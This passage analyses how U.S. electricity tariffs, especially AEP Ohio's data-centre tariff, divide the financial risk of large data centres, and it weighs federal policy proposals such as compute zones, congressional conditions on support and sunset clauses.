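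A data centre's owner could pay into a decommissioning fund while the site is earning money, so that a bankruptcy doesn't leave the county with an empty building to demolish. American nuclear operators must set money aside in this way. Data centres leave far less contamination, so a modest bond might be enough. The Oklahoma utility OG&E has proposed a fund with a different purpose, according to KGOU's *OG&E proposes new data center agreement* (2026). Large customers would pay in $25 million to $30 million a year, which regulators could use to reduce other customers' bills.

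### How an Ohio electricity tariff divides the risk

In electricity regulation, a tariff is a utility's published list of prices and conditions. Regulators increasingly approve special tariffs for very large customers. They approved 29 in 2025, and 77 more were pending in 36 states by spring 2026, according to HPPR's *Xcel proposes new rate scale for data centers* (2026).

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped accepting new data centres in March 2023 to study how the expected demand would affect the grid, according to Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*. Two groups then proposed rival terms for reopening. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO, 2025) chose the terms AEP Ohio had agreed with the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate, Walmart and others. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a manufacturers' group had backed the other plan. The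 consumer advocate's *Data Centers in Ohio* (Ohio Consumers' Counsel, 2026) says the rejected plan would have moved more of the cost onto households.

AEP Ohio's current terms (2026) apply to new data centres above 25 megawatts. A customer may take up to four years to reach full power and must then stay for eight more. Throughout this period, it pays for a minimum level of demand, whether or not it uses that much power. For large sites, the minimum is 85 percent of contracted capacity.

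A 200-megawatt data centre that takes the full four years would pay for at least 85 megawatts in its first year, 110.5 in the second, 136 in the third and 153 in the fourth. It would pay for at least 170 from the fifth year to the twelfth. The price per megawatt changes over time with transmission charges and other items, so the commitment is easier to follow as a share of the total.

The company must also provide collateral or a guarantee worth half its total minimum charges, unless it has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash. The utility reduces this amount by a year's charges for each year the company pays on time. The table assumes constant prices and no later reassessment.

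| End of year | Minimum charges still to pay | Collateral left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 82% | 32% |
| 6 | 55% | 5% |
| 7 | 46% | None |
| 9 | 28% | None |

If the company closes the site after year 3 but remains solvent, it owes the other 82 percent. It can ask the utility to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data centre. It can't pay to leave the contract until the end of year 9, when the exit fee equals the minimum charges for the three years remaining.

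If the company goes bankrupt after year 3, the collateral covers 32 percent and leaves 50 percent at risk. After year 7, 46 percent is still owed and there may be no collateral. AEP Ohio can ask for more collateral when a customer's finances worsen, but a company in trouble may be unable to provide it. Other customers would probably have to cover whatever the utility failed to recover. Exit fees and seized collateral are meant to reduce that burden. Power Magazine reports that the settlement requires AEP Ohio to propose a way to pass that money back to its retail customers.

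AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* requires a developer that cancels before its connection is ready, or delays by more than a year, to repay all of the utility's construction costs.

The hardest case to insure against is a slump in the whole industry. The commission warned of "systematic, data center industry-wide risks" in a passage quoted by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. If many AI companies failed at once, a bankrupt site's collateral might be gone and no other data centre operator would want its capacity. The tariff also barely covers closures ordered by a government. Customers must pay if they choose to stop, but a company ordered to close could argue that it had not chosen to.

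Other states have divided the risk differently. A Michigan tariff runs for at least 15 years and charges a customer that leaves early for every remaining month, though the utility must try to find another use for the capacity (National Law Review, *MPSC Approves Consumers Energy Tariff for Large Data Centers*, 2025). Pennsylvania's model tariff charges the remaining minimum payments or the unrecovered cost of the network, whichever is greater (National Law Review, *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff for Large Load Customers*). That formula protects households better, but it is only guidance for utilities. Under Duke Energy's proposed terms in North Carolina, a data centre that left early would pay only a fraction of its remaining balance for some grid upgrades (WFAE, *Duke Energy comes to an agreement on long-sought large load tariff*, 2026).

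Ohio's regulators have changed the rules for data centres despite long contracts. According to The VW Independent's *PUCO issues customer protection order* (2026), in August 2026 they ordered data centres that return to AEP Ohio's default electricity supply to give 180 days' notice and pay the full cost of the power bought for them. The order also covers data centres that had signed before the tariff existed. Companies could challenge new rules like these under the Constitution, but according to WilmerHale's *State Regulation Of Data Centers* (2026), claims over property or contract rights would probably need extraordinary facts, such as a ban on existing data centres.

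### Did the tariff remove speculative projects?

AEP Ohio says its tariff reduced the amount of power data center developers requested. According to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*, developers had expressed interest in more than 30,000 megawatts before the tariff, about three times the highest demand of all the utility's customers in recent years. They applied for about 13,000 megawatts once they had to pay for a study. After seeing the contracts, they signed for 5,642 megawatts, 81 percent less than the amount they were first interested in.

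The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the state's Supreme Court, disputes the starting figure of 30,000. Its president said AEP Ohio had used that number with the media but never as a planning forecast, according to Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). If so, the tariff removed projects that planners had already discounted. The fall from 13,000 to 5,642 is better evidence of the tariff's effect, because the developers behind the 13,000 had named a site and paid a fee.

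Even that fall doesn't prove that the missing projects were speculative. Some developers may have had real plans and taken them to a state with easier terms, which is the danger that the Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) warns about. To distinguish speculative projects from ones that moved, someone would have to check whether the projects that dropped out opened elsewhere.

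Large developers have kept signing power contracts in Ohio. In October 2026, AEP Ohio's parent company reported that its contracted large loads had risen by 22 percent to 84 gigawatts, mainly because of SB Energy's 10.4-gigawatt project in the state (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). That project has federal backing, so it is weak evidence of how smaller developers respond.

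The tariff also arrived late. AEP Ohio had already signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts, more than two-thirds of its February 2026 total, and those customers kept a lower minimum charge of 60 percent.

### Faster building in exchange for stronger security

IFP's main proposal is "special compute zones", where the federal government would help companies build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. Companies would get faster permits and help financing power plants. In return, they would have to protect their models from theft by foreign governments, with measures such as background checks on staff, secure hardware and tests in which government experts try to break in.

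A developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind one that doesn't, so each has a reason to spend too little. A security condition that applies to everyone in the zones would reduce that disadvantage. The CHIPS Act is a precedent for attaching such conditions to public money.

This exchange is weak because a company receives its faster permit once and keeps the benefit, while its security duties continue for years and need an agency willing to enforce them. Trump's July 2025 order showed how easily a president can separate the benefits from the duties, since it kept federal land and faster reviews but dropped most of Biden's security terms. The duties would be safer if they were written into each lease or loan agreement, with the government able to end the lease or demand repayment after a serious breach. A later president could still decline to enforce them, but a new executive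 order would not erase them.

Some of IFP's legal suggestions would also make mistakes harder to correct. IFP proposes using the Defense Production Act to shorten or waive environmental reviews and perhaps to override local zoning, and using secrecy rules to keep some reviews from the public. Opponents would then have fewer ways to challenge a bad site before construction, when changing course is cheapest. West Virginia's legislature has already barred local governments from limiting data centres "in any way", citing competition with China as one reason, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. A zone could offer fast decisions without these powers if officials chose the site publicly and completed one review before inviting companies to bid.

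### AI Now's case for congressional oversight

AI Now wants Congress to take control of the support that the July 2025 order offers, including loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy a project's output. Congress could do this by attaching conditions when it provides the money. Companies that broke the conditions would automatically repay a proportionate amount, and repeated breaches would end the support. Officials would check compliance against independent records, such as payroll data when a company has promised jobs.

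These proposals would suit a government that supports the buildout as well as one that doubts it. Automatic repayment matters because an official who has promoted a project may be reluctant to declare it a failure. But AI Now includes faster permits among the benefits to recover, and nobody can return the time saved, so the government would have to put a price on it in advance.

Annual votes on money already promised would bring back the uncertainty that raises investors' costs. Congress could avoid this by setting aside the full cost of each commitment when an agency signs it, and voting each year only on new ones. Tax breaks need separate treatment because most continue without a vote until Congress changes the law.

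Much of AI Now's programme aims to stop or transform the buildout rather than keep it reversible. AI Now would prefer no private data centres on federal land. If Congress allowed any data centres there, it would require public ownership and renewable power and forbid defence research. Few of the companies that governments are now trying to attract would build on those terms. AI Now's proposed national moratorium would be temporary, but its length would depend on how quickly governments wrote new rules.

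### Do sunset clauses work when renewal is routine?

A sunset clause prevents a policy from continuing merely because nobody repealed it. It directly addresses the fading attention that Freitas-Groff found behind the survival of old referendum measures. But policies with expiry dates can still last through repeated renewals. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act more than fifty times, and the Energy Department has repeatedly renewed its 90-day orders to keep power plants open.

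A deadline is useful even when renewal is routine. If programmes had only a 5 percent chance of ending at each renewal, about 40 percent would be gone by the tenth. A deadline also gives critics a date to organise around and a chance to change the terms. Congress used the 1975 renewal of the nuclear liability law to make reactor owners share more of the cost of an accident.

The deadline works badly when legislators put the renewal into a must-pass bill, as they did with the Defense Production Act in September 2026. A separate vote would help, as would an independent evaluation published a few months earlier. Virginia's auditors produced such an evaluation of the state's tax exemption, and their estimate that the state recovers 22 cents per dollar gave opponents a much stronger argument than a general complaint about subsidies. Legislators could also make the benefit shrink each year unless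 they voted to restore it, so that inaction would reduce support gradually instead of ending it overnight.

Investors most need to know whether projects that already have support will keep it. Under the nuclear liability law, existing plants kept their cover when the power to protect new ones lapsed. Data-centre policies could do the same for a fixed period, long enough to recover the cost of the buildings but not of several generations of chips. Virginia's design is less cautious because the largest investors can keep their exemption for longest, which makes the deadline weakest for the companies with the most to spend on defending the exemption.
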